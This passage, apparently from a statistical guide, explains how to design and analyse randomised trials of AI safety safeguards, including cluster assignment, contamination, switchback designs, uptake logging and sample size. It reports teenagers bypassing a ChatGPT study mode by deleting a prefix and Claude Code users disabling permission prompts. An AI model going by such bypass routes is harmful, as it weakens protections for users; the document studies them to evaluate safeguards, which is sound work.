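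The weakest part of the calculation is usually ρ. Most values in practice lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, and that range is too wide to plan with. Even at ρ = 0.05, the design effect for equal teams of 50 would be 3.45. The company can estimate ρ from its own past records of losses. It should use the harm outcome rather than a more frequent one, such as unsafe approvals, because ρ for a yes-or-no outcome depends on how common the outcome is.

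### From single conversations to whole regions

A chatbot company could assign the safeguard separately to each conversation, the smallest possible unit. This gives very precise estimates because the same person has conversations with and without the safeguard, so differences between careful and careless people largely cancel out. But one conversation can affect the same person's later ones. Someone blocked by a filter can open a new chat and may get one without the filter, and someone who learns from a warning in the morning still remembers it in the afternoon. Researchers also can't attribute a harm that develops over weeks to a single chat. Assigning by conversation is therefore mainly useful for outcomes within the conversation, such as an unsafe reply.

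Assigning the safeguard by account keeps all of a person's conversations in one group, and is as precise as assigning it by person as long as each account belongs to one person. It doesn't help when several people share a login, or when one person has a work account with the safeguard and a private one without it. A household is the natural unit for a family that shares a subscription or a tablet. Households are small, so using them reduces precision only modestly, but the company may not know who lives together and might have to rely on billing addresses. Friends and classmates in different groups will still talk to each other.

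Assigning the safeguard by team keeps the shared folders, scripts and contact lists of the running example within one unit, but some people belong to two teams and some folders belong to several. Assigning it by organisation avoids both problems, and also covers company-wide training and administrators who change a setting for everyone at once. A professional who uses a tool on behalf of many people can also be a unit, like the clinicians in the Kenyan studies.

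A trial can assign whole regions when the groups would otherwise compete for the same service. If a safeguard refers more chatbot users to a local crisis line, waiting times may increase for callers in the comparison group too, which would make the safeguard look better than it is. Assigning all users in the area served by one crisis line to the same group avoids this. It also helps contain the effects of local news coverage, though people travel and move between regions. Finally, a company can assign time periods, switching the safeguard on or off for everyone at once. No comparison group is then using the service at the same time, so the safeguard can't affect one, but its effects can persist into the next period.

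The table shows how much precision a trial with 100,000 users loses when it assigns the safeguard to larger units. The sizes and correlations are invented, and clusters of the same kind are equal in size.

| Unit | Users per unit | Assumed ρ | Design effect | Number of units | Equivalent number of independent users |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Household | 4 | 0.10 | 1.30 | 25,000 | 76,900 |
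| Team | 50 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 2,000 | 50,500 |
| Organisation | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10.99 | 100 | 9,100 |
| Region | 10,000 | 0.002 | 21.00 | 10 | 4,800 |

People in one region resemble each other far less than people in one household, but the regions are so large that their design effect is much greater. Hemming and Taljaard recommend assigning at the lowest level possible, after weighing the risk of contamination against the need for enough units.

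### How much contamination is tolerable

Assigning individuals and accepting some contamination can be better than assigning clusters. Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues (2021) compared the two designs in *Contamination* and found that contamination can be surprisingly high before individual assignment needs a larger sample than cluster assignment.

In the simplest case, a share *c* of the comparison group gets the full benefit of the safeguard. The measured effect shrinks to (1 − *c*) times its true size, and the number of users needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *c*)². Individual assignment needs fewer users than group assignment when this factor is smaller than the design effect, or equivalently when *c* is below 1 − 1/√(design effect). This limit is 29% for a design effect of 1.98 and 38% for 2.62. Hemming and colleagues considered only continuous outcomes, so these limits are approximate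 for a harm recorded as yes or no.

Actual contamination is often lower than that. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* (Magill, Knight and colleagues, 2019) examined 234 mental-health trials. In the 23 that measured whether each comparison participant had received the treatment, the median share who had was 13%, and the middle half of the trials ranged from 5% to 33%. The main causes were staff who treated both groups and conversations between people in different groups. At 13% contamination, individual assignment would underestimate the benefit by 13% and need 32% more users than a trial with no contamination, while assigning equal teams of 50 would need 98% more.

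A pilot can settle which unit to assign when nobody knows how much contamination to expect. *Set up and assessment of progression criteria for internal pilots* describes a school trial of a toothbrushing programme that first assigned year groups within schools, which required fewer schools. The researchers kept the option of switching to whole schools in case pupils passed on the programme's text messages or a teacher gave the lesson to the wrong class. *Promoting smoking cessation and preventing relapse to tobacco use*, a feasibility study with psychiatric inpatients, planned to consider assigning whole wards in the main trial if the programme appeared to have changed the smoking of more than 30% of the comparison group.

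The argument for assigning individual users depends on contamination working in one direction. Hemming and colleagues treat the diluted estimate as a lower bound on the true effect, which is reasonable when the only problem is that comparison users get some of the safeguard. The estimate may not be a lower bound for the confirmation step if users also hand risky jobs to colleagues. The company also sells the agent to whole teams, so it needs to know the effect of giving everyone on a team the step, including any benefit colleagues pass on to each other. Both are good reasons to assign the step by team here.

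### Few clusters and chance imbalance

Random assignment makes groups similar only on average, so with just ten assignments the groups can easily differ. Suppose the company assigns ten organisations, five to each group, and two of them are law firms whose staff share confidential files all day. The chance that both firms end up in the same group is four in nine. If the company instead assigned 2,000 teams separately, 400 of them in law firms, a split nearly that uneven would almost never happen. Having many users in each organisation does not reduce the risk of imbalance, because ten organisations with 10,000 users each still provide only ten independent assignments.

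A trial with very few clusters may be unable to give a convincing result. Suppose six clusters are randomly divided into two groups of three, and all three with the safeguard do better than all three without it. There are 20 ways to make that division. Even if the safeguard had no effect, the three best clusters would end up in the same group in 2 of the 20, or 10% of the time. With eight clusters in two groups of four, there are 70 possible divisions, and the equivalent chance is 2 in 70, or 2.9%. For this reason, Hemming and Taljaard give eight as the minimum for a two-group trial to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. They recommend many more, and a statistical correction for small samples when there are fewer than about 40.

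Stratified assignment reduces chance imbalance. The company sorts clusters into strata by something that predicts the harm, such as past loss rate, size or industry, and then randomly assigns half of each stratum to the safeguard. If the two law firms formed their own stratum, each group would always get one. The company should use only a few such features, because if it divides ten organisations by industry, size, country and past losses, most strata will contain only one organisation, which can't be split between the groups.

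Matched assignment pairs the most similar clusters and randomly gives the safeguard to one of each pair. Rutterford and colleagues show that if the correlation in outcome between the members of a pair is *r*, an unmatched trial needs 1/(1 − *r*) times as many users for the same precision. At *r* = 0.3, that is 43% more. But if one cluster leaves the trial, a matched analysis can no longer use its partner either. In trials with a few large clusters, an analyst can avoid this loss by ignoring the pairs and including every remaining cluster. Hemming and Taljaard note that matching has often proved less useful than expected.

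Another method, covariate-constrained randomisation, balances several features at once. A computer finds the possible assignments in which the groups are similar and randomly chooses one of them. *Covariate-constrained randomization in cluster randomized 2x2 factorial trials* tested the method in simulations with 8 and 12 clinics, and it balanced the groups better than simple randomisation. It did not always make a real effect easier to detect. In one setting, where eight clinics differed greatly in ways that strongly affected the outcome, the chance of detecting the effect was 24% with the constrained method and 33% with simple randomisation. The analysis did not adjust for the balanced features, so it was too cautious because it still allowed for chance differences that the assignment had removed. Hemming and Taljaard advise always adjusting for these features, advice that also applies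 to stratified trials.

### People who join after the assignment

In an individually randomised trial, people normally enrol before they learn their group. In a cluster trial, researchers often assign the clusters first, so people enrol when they or their recruiter already know which group they will be in. Magill and colleagues found that 42% of the cluster trials in their review had assigned treatments before obtaining consent, compared with 4% of the individually randomised trials.

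The groups can then differ for reasons unrelated to the safeguard. Suppose each team starts with 50 users who have a 4% risk of a loss. Managers then add ten especially cautious new employees, each with a 2% risk, to every team that has the confirmation step, because they think people who handle sensitive files belong there. The average risk in those teams falls to 3.67% even if the step does nothing. If managers instead moved their most accident-prone staff there, the step would appear to cause harm. Unlike contamination, this bias can go in either direction, and a larger sample does not reduce it.

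Hemming and colleagues discuss a trial in Uganda of a drug against severe bleeding after childbirth, in which researchers assigned treatments to six health facilities rather than to individual women. Staff and patients knew which treatment each facility was offering. The two groups had substantially different numbers of women and differed in how many had HIV or anaemia. Hemming and colleagues suggest that assigning women individually might have been sounder, since they would have enrolled before anyone knew their treatment.

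A software company can avoid most of this problem by saving a list of every team's members before it assigns teams to the safeguard, then following everyone on that list, including those who change teams or stop using the agent. If it must include newcomers, it should count all of them automatically rather than let a manager choose. It can also hide which teams have the safeguard from whoever decides which team a new employee joins.

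### Parallel groups

The simplest rollout gives the safeguard to a random half of the teams and withholds it from the others for the whole trial. Because the two groups run side by side, the analysis needs no assumptions about how losses change over time. The company needs many teams and must be able to withhold the safeguard from half of them for long enough to count the harm, which takes 120 days in the running example, including the time for late losses to surface. Recording each team's loss rate before the trial and adjusting for it can make the estimate considerably more precise with little extra work. If the safeguard works, the comparison teams can get it afterwards.

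This is the best plan for the confirmation step, with teams stratified by past losses and size. The other plans make sense mainly when this one can't be used.

### A stepped rollout

In a stepped-wedge trial, all clusters start without the safeguard and receive it in a random order until every cluster has it. In *The stepped wedge trial design*, an early review of 12 studies and protocols, Brown and Lilford (2006) give two reasons for using this design. Organisers may expect the intervention to do more good than harm, so withholding it permanently seems unethical, or they may be unable to introduce it everywhere at once.

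*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* disputes the first reason. If the main purpose is to measure the effect, and there is little doubt that the intervention helps, nothing justifies making some clusters wait. The design is appropriate when an organisation is introducing something for its benefits and has to do so in phases anyway. A company that can train only a quarter of its customers every three months is in this position, and choosing the order at random adds almost no burden. But the order is no longer random if customers choose their own dates.

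The main difficulty is separating the safeguard's effect from changes over time, because teams have the safeguard mostly in the later periods. Suppose four equal groups of teams receive it one quarter apart, and losses are falling anyway, from 4.0% to 3.8%, 3.6%, 3.4% and 3.2% over five quarters. Even if the safeguard has no effect, losses average 3.8% across the periods without it and 3.4% across the periods with it. Comparing these averages would make the safeguard appear to reduce losses by 0.4 percentage points. The analyst has to compare teams that have the safeguard with teams still waiting for it in the same quarter, or include the trend in the statistical model. *Analysis and reporting of stepped wedge randomised controlled trials* reviewed ten such trials published from 2010 to 2014 and found one that had not accounted for time trends at all.

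Hemming and Taljaard point out that many analyses also assume an intervention takes full effect immediately and that the effect doesn't fade. A confirmation step may well become less effective over time, because users could read the first messages carefully and click through the later ones. The organisers should plan to estimate the effect separately for the first, second and later quarters of use.

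*Designing a stepped wedge trial* distinguishes trials that follow the same people through both conditions from trials in which each new arrival experiences only one. Users of the agent would experience both and could carry habits from one to the other. A crisis referral for first-time users of a chatbot fits the second type better. With a 90-day outcome, the five-quarter rollout would also take about 16 months, and the company would probably replace the agent's model several times in that time.

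### Alternating periods

A company can also switch the safeguard on and off at random times for a whole product, city or customer, a design known as a switchback. The idea comes from farming. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) cites work from 1941 in which researchers alternated the diets of dairy cows to see how each diet affected milk yield. Each cow served as its own comparison, as each product, city or customer does in a safeguard trial. Hemming and Taljaard say that switching in both directions is the most efficient design for a fixed number of clusters, but they warn against it where effects carry over from one period to the next.

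Carry-over is the effect a safeguard still has after it is turned off. For example, a contact list that someone corrected on Monday, when the safeguard was on, is still correct on Tuesday, when it is off. If half the benefit of the confirmation step lasted into the periods without it, the measured benefit would be half the true benefit.

Xiong and Chin (2024) show in *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* that switching between treatment and control less often reduces the bias from carry-over but increases the variance, because outcomes close together in time resemble each other. They used past data from a ride-sharing platform to choose the schedule, which reduced the mean squared error by 33% compared with the platform's existing design.

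A second remedy is to discard the data collected during a fixed period after every switch, called the burn-in period. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* examines a model in which carry-over fades gradually. Without burn-in, halving the error takes at least eight times as many periods, compared with four times as many if there were no carry-over. Well-chosen burn-in periods removed much of this disadvantage. A company with many customers can also give each its own schedule and combine the results, as *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) recommends. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) develops such a design, which balances the schedules across units and allows for carry-over.

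Testing a safeguard by turning it on and off in alternating periods works only if its effect ends soon after it is turned off, and if the harm happens quickly and has a clear time stamp. An invisible filter that stops an agent from emailing passwords could qualify, but a warning that teaches people something would not, nor would a measure against slow harms such as emotional dependence.

### A randomised encouragement

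If the safeguard is already available to everyone and the company can't or won't take it away, the company can still randomly choose which users or teams to encourage to switch it on, for example with an invitation and a one-click button. It then compares everyone it encouraged with everyone it did not.

The encouragement has to change behaviour substantially. If it raises use of the confirmation step from 10% to 40%, it changes what only 30% of users do. The difference in harm between the groups is then about 30% of what it would be if everyone in one group used the step and nobody in the other did, and detecting it requires about 11 times as many users (1/0.3²). Researchers can later calculate the effect on the users who changed their behaviour, known as the complier effect.

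That calculation is also valid only if the invitation affects harm solely by getting people to use the safeguard. A warning in the invitation that agents sometimes delete the wrong folder may make people more careful even if they never press the button. The company could send the comparison group the same warning without the invitation, so that the groups differ only in whether they were invited. It should also invite whole teams if colleagues are likely to forward the message.

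## Measuring uptake and setting the size of the trial

A safeguard that people can leave off or click through needs a larger trial, as does a weak encouragement. The company therefore needs a realistic forecast of uptake before it decides how many teams to enrol. It also has to define "uptake", which can refer to several very different numbers.

### Stages of uptake

Suppose the company assigns the confirmation step to 20 teams with 1,000 users in total. Its logs might show these invented counts:

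| Stage | Users | What the company logs | How the count can mislead |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Offered | 950 | The invitation appeared on the user's screen | An email in an unread inbox may count as an offer |
| Active | 400 | The user's setting is on | The setting can be on while the safeguard isn't working |
| Triggered | 390 | The agent proposed an action that calls for confirmation | Users can write exceptions that stop the message |
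| Seen | 370 | The message appeared on the screen | A message that the user dismissed at once also counts |
| Heeded | 120 | The user cancelled or changed an action | Approving may have been the right response |
| Still in use after six months | 250 | The setting is on at day 180 | Users who have left may vanish from the total |

The company could truthfully report an uptake of 95%, 40% or 12%. It should publish all six counts, each as a share of the 1,000 users it assigned. That total should still include the 50 users who never received the offer, perhaps because they were on leave or had an old version of the app.

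It can be hard to establish whether a safeguard is active. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17, and parents who link their account to their child's can receive safety alerts. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but received no alerts. They received alerts only for accounts that already had weeks of such conversations.

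OpenAI disputes the result. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, the company said alerts may take hours to become active after accounts are linked, and much of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media replied that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. Whichever is right, a log of linked accounts would have counted teenagers as protected when no alert would have reached their parents. A company can check for this by running a known test case through a sample of accounts that its records list as active.

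Users can also bypass a safeguard without switching it off. ChatGPT lets parents set Study Hours, during which new chats open in a tutoring mode. Common Sense Media found that teenagers could exit this mode by deleting a prefix from their message, which would leave the parent's setting on.

How often a safeguard triggers depends on its rule and on any exceptions users add. If confirmation messages fall by half in a month, the agent may be proposing fewer risky actions, or users may have told it to stop asking. The company should log each new exception so it can distinguish between these explanations.

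A message counts as seen once it has appeared on the screen, even if the user dismissed it without reading it. Response times can identify some of these cases, since a user who dismisses a 30-word message in half a second hasn't read it. A long response time is less informative, because the user may have been away from the screen.

Heeding is the hardest stage to log. Most of the actions an agent proposes are harmless, so careful and careless users alike will approve nearly all of them. A user may also cancel an action out of annoyance and then delete the wrong folder by hand. The most direct test is to plant a dangerous proposal that cannot run and record who approves it. The company should do this with users outside the trial, because people who know that some messages are tests may read the others more carefully.

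Measuring continued use requires a fixed date and a fixed list of people. For example, a company might assign 1,000 people, of whom 400 switch the step on. If 100 of those 400 have left the company's service by day 180, and 250 of the other 300 still have the step on, the company might report that 83% of current users kept it. But only 25% of the 1,000 people assigned still have it on.

### Shadow mode

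In October 2026, The Indian Express reported OpenAI's finding that in nearly half of the teenage conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user paused or ended the chat within five minutes. But many chats end within any five-minute period. If 40% of these users would have stopped anyway, the reminder accounts for only about ten percentage points.

The company can get the missing comparison by running the safeguard in shadow mode for the comparison group, which means logging what it would have done without showing it or letting it act. For the break reminder, the software would record when a reminder was due, display nothing, and note whether the chat ended within five minutes.

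For the confirmation step, the same software would check every proposed deletion and share against the same rule in all teams. When an action triggers the rule, users who have the step switched on see the message. For everyone else, including users in the safeguard teams who left the step off, the software records that the message would have appeared and lets the action go ahead. If the company logged triggers only for users who switched the step on, it would be comparing a self-selected group with everyone in the comparison teams.

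Using shadow mode, the company can measure how often comparison users cancelled or reversed the same kind of action without seeing a message, and subtract that rate from the rate in the safeguard teams. Shadow mode cannot show whether the comparison users would have read or heeded a message.

Shadow logs can also make the estimate of harm more precise. When a safeguard triggers for few people, including everyone else, whose outcomes it doesn't change, dilutes the effect and adds random variation, as *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) explains. An analyst can instead compare only the users for whom the safeguard triggered, or would have triggered, and scale the result to the whole group. Deng, Kanai and Salama-Manteau (2021) state in *Zero to Hero* that this reduces the variance roughly 20-fold when the safeguard triggers for 5% of users.

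The gain from restricting the analysis may be much smaller when the outcome is harm. Suppose the company narrows the confirmation step to outside shares and very large deletions, which 30% of users attempt within 90 days. Of every 1,000 comparison users, 40 suffer a loss or exposure, and 30 of those 40 are among the 300 who attempt such an action. In the safeguard group, the number harmed among those 300 falls to 22, while the number among the other users stays at ten. Restricting the analysis to the 300 would reduce the required size of the trial by only about a third, because most of the harm, and therefore most of its random variation, occurs among them.

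*Network experimentation at scale* (2020) sets out two assumptions that this analysis needs. Assignment must not change who triggers the safeguard, and people who never trigger it must have the same outcomes regardless of how anyone is assigned. The confirmation step could violate the first assumption because a user who has seen one message may stop asking the agent to delete things. The company should therefore sort users by whether they ever trigger the step and count their losses from the first time they do. The step could also violate the second assumption, since a user who never triggers it may still benefit when a colleague corrects the shared contact list.

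The company can partly check the first assumption by comparing the share of users with at least one trigger in each group. If the shares are 30% and 24%, for example, the triggered users in the two groups probably differ in other ways too. In a trial that assigns teams, it would be safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and treat the comparison of triggered users as secondary.

Running the safeguard's software for everyone also costs money. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) notes that identifying every trigger takes considerable resources, and examines using a sample instead. The bias from sampling is inversely proportional to the sample size. Deng and colleagues offer a method for trials that record triggers only in the group with the safeguard. In a real experiment and in simulations, the method could be about as precise as if the researchers had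 known the triggers in both groups.

### Published figures on uptake

Parental controls are among the best-known optional safeguards on chatbots, but no company, regulator or survey appears to have published the share of families who use them. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes how a parent links an account to a teenager's and adjusts the teenager's settings. OpenAI does not appear to have said since then how many teenage accounts are linked. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* asserts that parental controls fail to help most families because people do not understand or adopt them, but gives no number.

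Pew Research Center's *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (2026) suggests an upper limit on the share of teenage chatbot users whose parents have linked an account to theirs. In a survey of 1,458 American parents in autumn 2025, 51% said that their teenager used chatbots, and about three in ten were unsure. Among teenagers, 64% said that they used them. Even if every parent who said yes was right, only about four in five teenage users would have a parent who knew about their use. The share with a linked account could be far lower.

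If a safeguard is on by default, parents don't have to turn it on. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that the company automatically moves users to the teenage version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. But a default doesn't reach teenagers whom the system fails to recognise. Common Sense Media registered test accounts as adults and used them over many days, and none of them switched, even when the tester claimed to be 13.

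The most detailed figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask for permission before it runs a command. These requests are similar to the confirmation step, except that users start with them and have to turn them off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission requests bypassed.

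Most requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show that people had stopped reading them. Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in a test environment and did not know which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

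These results suggest that a confirmation step can be active, triggered and seen, but that people rarely heed it. They call for some caution. Each tester faced one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the quickest to click. The testers also had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

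None of this gives the company a number for its own trial. The company would learn more by offering the confirmation step to a few teams for a month and logging the first five stages, from offered to heeded.

### How many users the trial needs

The company has to choose a significance level and a level of power. A two-sided significance level of 5% means that if the safeguard had no effect, the trial would wrongly find a difference, in either direction, 5% of the time. Power of 80% means that if the safeguard works as well as the company assumes, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

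If *p*₁ is the harm rate in the comparison group and *p*₂ is the rate in the safeguard group, the number of users needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The formula follows from the standard error of the difference, which measures how much the difference varies by chance. Its square is the expression in square brackets divided by *n*. A result is significant if the measured difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 2.80 from zero. Setting *p*₁ − *p*₂ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives the formula.

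Suppose everyone in the safeguard group uses the confirmation step, and it lowers the risk of a loss or exposure from 4% to 2%. Then

*n* = 2.80² × (0.0384 + 0.0196) / 0.02² ≈ 1,140.

If only 40% use it, and the other 60% keep their 4% risk, the rate in the safeguard group is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 4% = 3.2%. The difference shrinks from 2 percentage points to 0.8, and

*n* = 2.80² × (0.0384 + 0.0310) / 0.008² ≈ 8,500.

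These figures are for a trial that assigns users individually. The company assigns teams of 50, so it has to multiply the figures by the design effect of 1.98 and then divide by 50 to get the number of teams.

| Uptake | Harm rate in safeguard group | Difference (percentage points) | Users per group before clustering | Teams per group |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 2.0% | 2.0 | 1,140 | 46 |
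| 80% | 2.4% | 1.6 | 1,900 | 76 |
| 60% | 2.8% | 1.2 | 3,580 | 142 |
| 40% | 3.2% | 0.8 | 8,510 | 337 |
| 20% | 3.6% | 0.4 | 35,900 | 1,421 |

At 40% uptake, the trial needs 33,700 users in total, compared with 4,600 if everyone used the step. Uneven team sizes would increase the number of users needed further. With the design effect of 2.62 from the earlier example, the company would need 446 teams per group, averaging 50 users each.

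The number of users a trial needs is roughly proportional to one over uptake squared. If a share *u* of users take up a safeguard that lowers their risk by *D*, the difference between the groups is *uD*, and the formula divides by its square. Halving uptake halves the difference, so the standard error has to halve too, which takes four times as many users. By this rule, a trial with 40% uptake needs 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many users as one with full uptake. The actual ratio is about 7.5, because the safeguard group's harm rate is higher at low uptake and so varies more by chance.

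In this calculation, uptake means having the step switched on. The 2 points are the average benefit to everyone who has it on, including people who click through the messages without reading them. If the company also multiplied by the share who heed the messages, it would count the effect of ignored messages twice.

The calculation also assumes that people who switch the step on would have an average risk without it. If they are more careful than average, with a risk of 2% that the step halves to 1%, the safeguard reduces overall risk by only 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 percentage points. The company would then need 1,421 teams per group, even though uptake is still 40%. During a pilot, it should therefore check both how many people switch the step on and what their past losses were.

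If the company planned for full uptake but got 40%, it would have 46 teams per group and about 18% power. It would most likely find no significant difference and might drop a safeguard that halves the risk for those who use it. *The distillation method* warns of the same mistake in healthcare, where low participation can lead organisations to discard a programme that works for some patients.

### Choosing a forecast

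Clinical trials are a rough guide. A review of 569 trials found average non-compliance of almost 25%, according to *A systematic review of simulation studies which compare existing statistical methods*. Patients in those trials had generally agreed to take part and had a reason to want treatment. Office-tool users invited to see more messages will probably be less willing, so 75% compliance would be an optimistic forecast for the confirmation step.

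The uptake forecast should reflect ordinary use. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* advises basing the sample size on the level of compliance in usual care. If the company's staff phone every team during a pilot to explain the step, but will not phone later customers, uptake in the pilot will predict later uptake poorly.

Forecasts can still be wrong. *The Trial within Cohorts (TwiCs) study design in oncology* discusses trials that offer a treatment to some patients in a group that researchers are already following. In three of them, non-compliance differed from the forecast, and the researchers had to change the sample size partway through. Adding participants is harder when there are no more patients to recruit. The company would face the same problem if it had only 400 customer teams, so it should calculate the required sample size at several levels of uptake before the trial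 starts, as in the table above.

The company could also plan to check uptake after the first month and add teams if it is too low. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* suggests this approach when researchers cannot predict adherence. The company should base that decision on uptake alone. If it looked at the losses in each group and added teams only when the result was disappointing, it would increase the risk of a false positive. The framework also recommends allowing for dropouts. If the company expects to lose track of 10% of teams, it should enrol 337/0.9, or 375 rounded up, per group.

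### Ways to make the trial smaller

#### Raising uptake first

The number of teams required depends on the square of uptake, so small improvements to the product can make the trial much smaller. Raising uptake from 40% to 60% would reduce the trial from 337 teams per group to 142. The company could shorten the set-up, ask administrators to switch the step on for the whole team, or make it the default. Anthropic reports that one customer, Garner Health, made the automated check the default for all 550 employees.

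Turning a safeguard on by default can increase active use more than it increases how often users heed the safeguard. If active use rises from 40% to 90%, but the additional users pay less attention and benefit by only 1 point instead of 2, the overall difference would be 0.4 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3 points. Detecting that difference takes 119 teams per group, which is still far fewer than at 40% active use but more than the table's figure of fewer than 76 for a true uptake of 90%.

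Showing fewer, more important messages might also help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably rejected some of those plans because they were poor, so the gap does not prove that people examine plans more closely for danger.

These changes alter what the trial measures. A trial with the step on by default measures the effect of selling the product that way, and the result does not apply if the company later makes the step optional again. Another approach is to enrol only teams that have asked for the step and make a random half wait for it. Uptake would be high, but the company could not assume that less keen teams would benefit as much.

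#### Recruiting users at higher risk

If the company enrols teams in which 8% of users would normally suffer a loss or exposure, and the step still halves the risk for the 40% who use it, the rate falls to 6.4%. Detecting this difference takes 163 teams per group, less than half as many as before, provided the intracluster correlation stays at 0.02.

The trial would then estimate the benefit for high-risk teams. An average team might see the same relative reduction but only half the absolute reduction, and the step would take its users just as much time. People in riskier jobs may also respond differently to the messages.

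Several quarters of records, or a lasting feature of a team's work such as frequent sharing with outsiders, would identify high-risk teams more reliably than one bad quarter.

#### Following users for longer

If the trial runs for 180 days instead of 90, a steady risk of 4% per quarter adds up to about 7.8%. If the confirmation step keeps working equally well, the rate in the safeguard group is about 6.3%, and the trial needs 172 teams per group instead of 337.

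Doubling the length of the trial does little to reduce the number of teams needed if people stop using the step. If uptake falls to 20% in the second quarter, the rate in the safeguard group rises to about 6.7%, and the company needs 314 teams per group.

A longer trial measures how much harm the step prevents over six months of ordinary use, including the effect of any decline in attention. Many customers would find that more useful than a 90-day result. But more teams will cancel their subscriptions in that time, and the company may replace the agent's model before the trial ends.

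#### Adjusting for baseline data

Adjusting for each team's losses in the quarter before the trial reduces the number of teams needed to about 1 − *r*² times the unadjusted number, where *r* is the correlation between teams' loss rates in that quarter and in the trial quarter.

With 50 users per team and an intracluster correlation of 0.02, about half the variation in teams' recorded rates comes from underlying differences between teams, and the rest is chance. If those differences persist from one quarter to the next, *r* is about 0.5, and adjustment would reduce the number of teams needed per group by about a quarter, from 337 to roughly 250.

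Only this remedy leaves the company's question essentially unchanged, because it does not change the users, the safeguard or the follow-up. The adjustment must use only data from before the assignment. Adjusting for the number of risky actions that users approved during the trial, for example, would remove some of the benefit that the trial was meant to measure.

The company can combine baseline adjustment with any of the other changes. If it is willing to sell the agent with the confirmation step on by default, it would need about 90 teams per group instead of 119, or roughly 9,000 users in total. If it intends to keep the step optional, it should plan for about 250 teams per group and check uptake early.

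## Analysing the results when many people do not use the safeguard

Suppose the company keeps the confirmation step optional and runs the trial with 337 teams of 50 users in each group. Only one group is offered the step, and 40% of its users switch it on. After 90 days, 3.2% of all users in that group have suffered a loss or exposure, compared with 4.0% in the comparison group. This example leaves out the baseline adjustment to keep the arithmetic simple.

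The results can be used to estimate both the effect of offering the safeguard, which the company needs to know, and the effect of using it, which a user needs to know when deciding whether to switch it on. Random assignment is enough to estimate the effect of offering the safeguard. Estimating the effect of using it also requires assumptions about how people behave, and the most obvious methods give the wrong answer.

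### Why users and non-users are not comparable

In the safeguard teams, 0.5% of the people who used the step suffered harm, against 5.0% of those who did not. This difference of 4.5 percentage points overstates the step's effect, because the people who switched it on were more careful to begin with. Without the step, 2.5% of them would have suffered harm, so it lowered their risk by 2 percentage points. The table gives the figures per 1,000 users in each group.

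| Per 1,000 users | Would use the step if offered | Would not use it | Everyone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of users | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Harmed in the safeguard group | 2 (0.5%) | 30 (5.0%) | 32 (3.2%) |
| Harmed in the comparison group | 10 (2.5%) | 30 (5.0%) | 40 (4.0%) |

The company can see everything in the table except how the 40 harmed users in the comparison group divide between the two columns, because nobody in that group could switch the step on.

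*Intention-to-treat analyses and missing outcome data*, a 2024 tutorial, describes two common analyses that ignore this problem. An as-treated analysis groups people by what they received, regardless of assignment. Here it would compare the users in the safeguard group (0.5% harmed) with the non-users and the comparison group combined (70 harmed among 1,600 people), giving an estimated effect of −3.9 points. A per-protocol analysis keeps only people who did what their assignment prescribed. It would compare the same users with the comparison group alone (4.0% harmed), giving an estimate of −3.5 points. The true effect on these users is −2.0 points.

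Both methods would find a benefit even if the step did nothing. In that case 2.5% of its users would suffer harm, still 1.5 percentage points below the comparison group and 2.5 points below the non-users. Medical trials have the same problem, because patients who take their pills as instructed tend to look after themselves in other ways too. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, lists this "healthy adherers bias" among the reasons that leaving out people who did not adhere can compromise the randomisation.

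### Calculating the two effects

The intention-to-treat effect is 3.2 − 4.0 = −0.8 points. The calculation ignores who used the step, so the difference in risk between users and non-users does not distort it.

With 16,850 users per group and a design effect of 1.98, the standard error of this difference is

√[1.98 × (0.0384 + 0.0310) / 16,850] ≈ 0.0029,

or 0.29 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −1.4 to −0.2. Offering the step therefore seems to prevent harm to somewhere between 2 and 14 users in every 1,000.

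The effect of using the step follows from the table by subtraction. In the safeguard group, 600 of every 1,000 people did not use the step, and 30 of those 600 were harmed. Because assignment was random, the comparison group should contain about 600 people of the same kind. If the offer made no difference to people who ignored it, about 30 of these 600 were harmed too. Of the 40 people harmed in the comparison group, that leaves about 10 among the 400 who would have used the step. Among those 400, using the step reduced the number harmed from about 10 to 2, or from about 2.5% to 0.5%.

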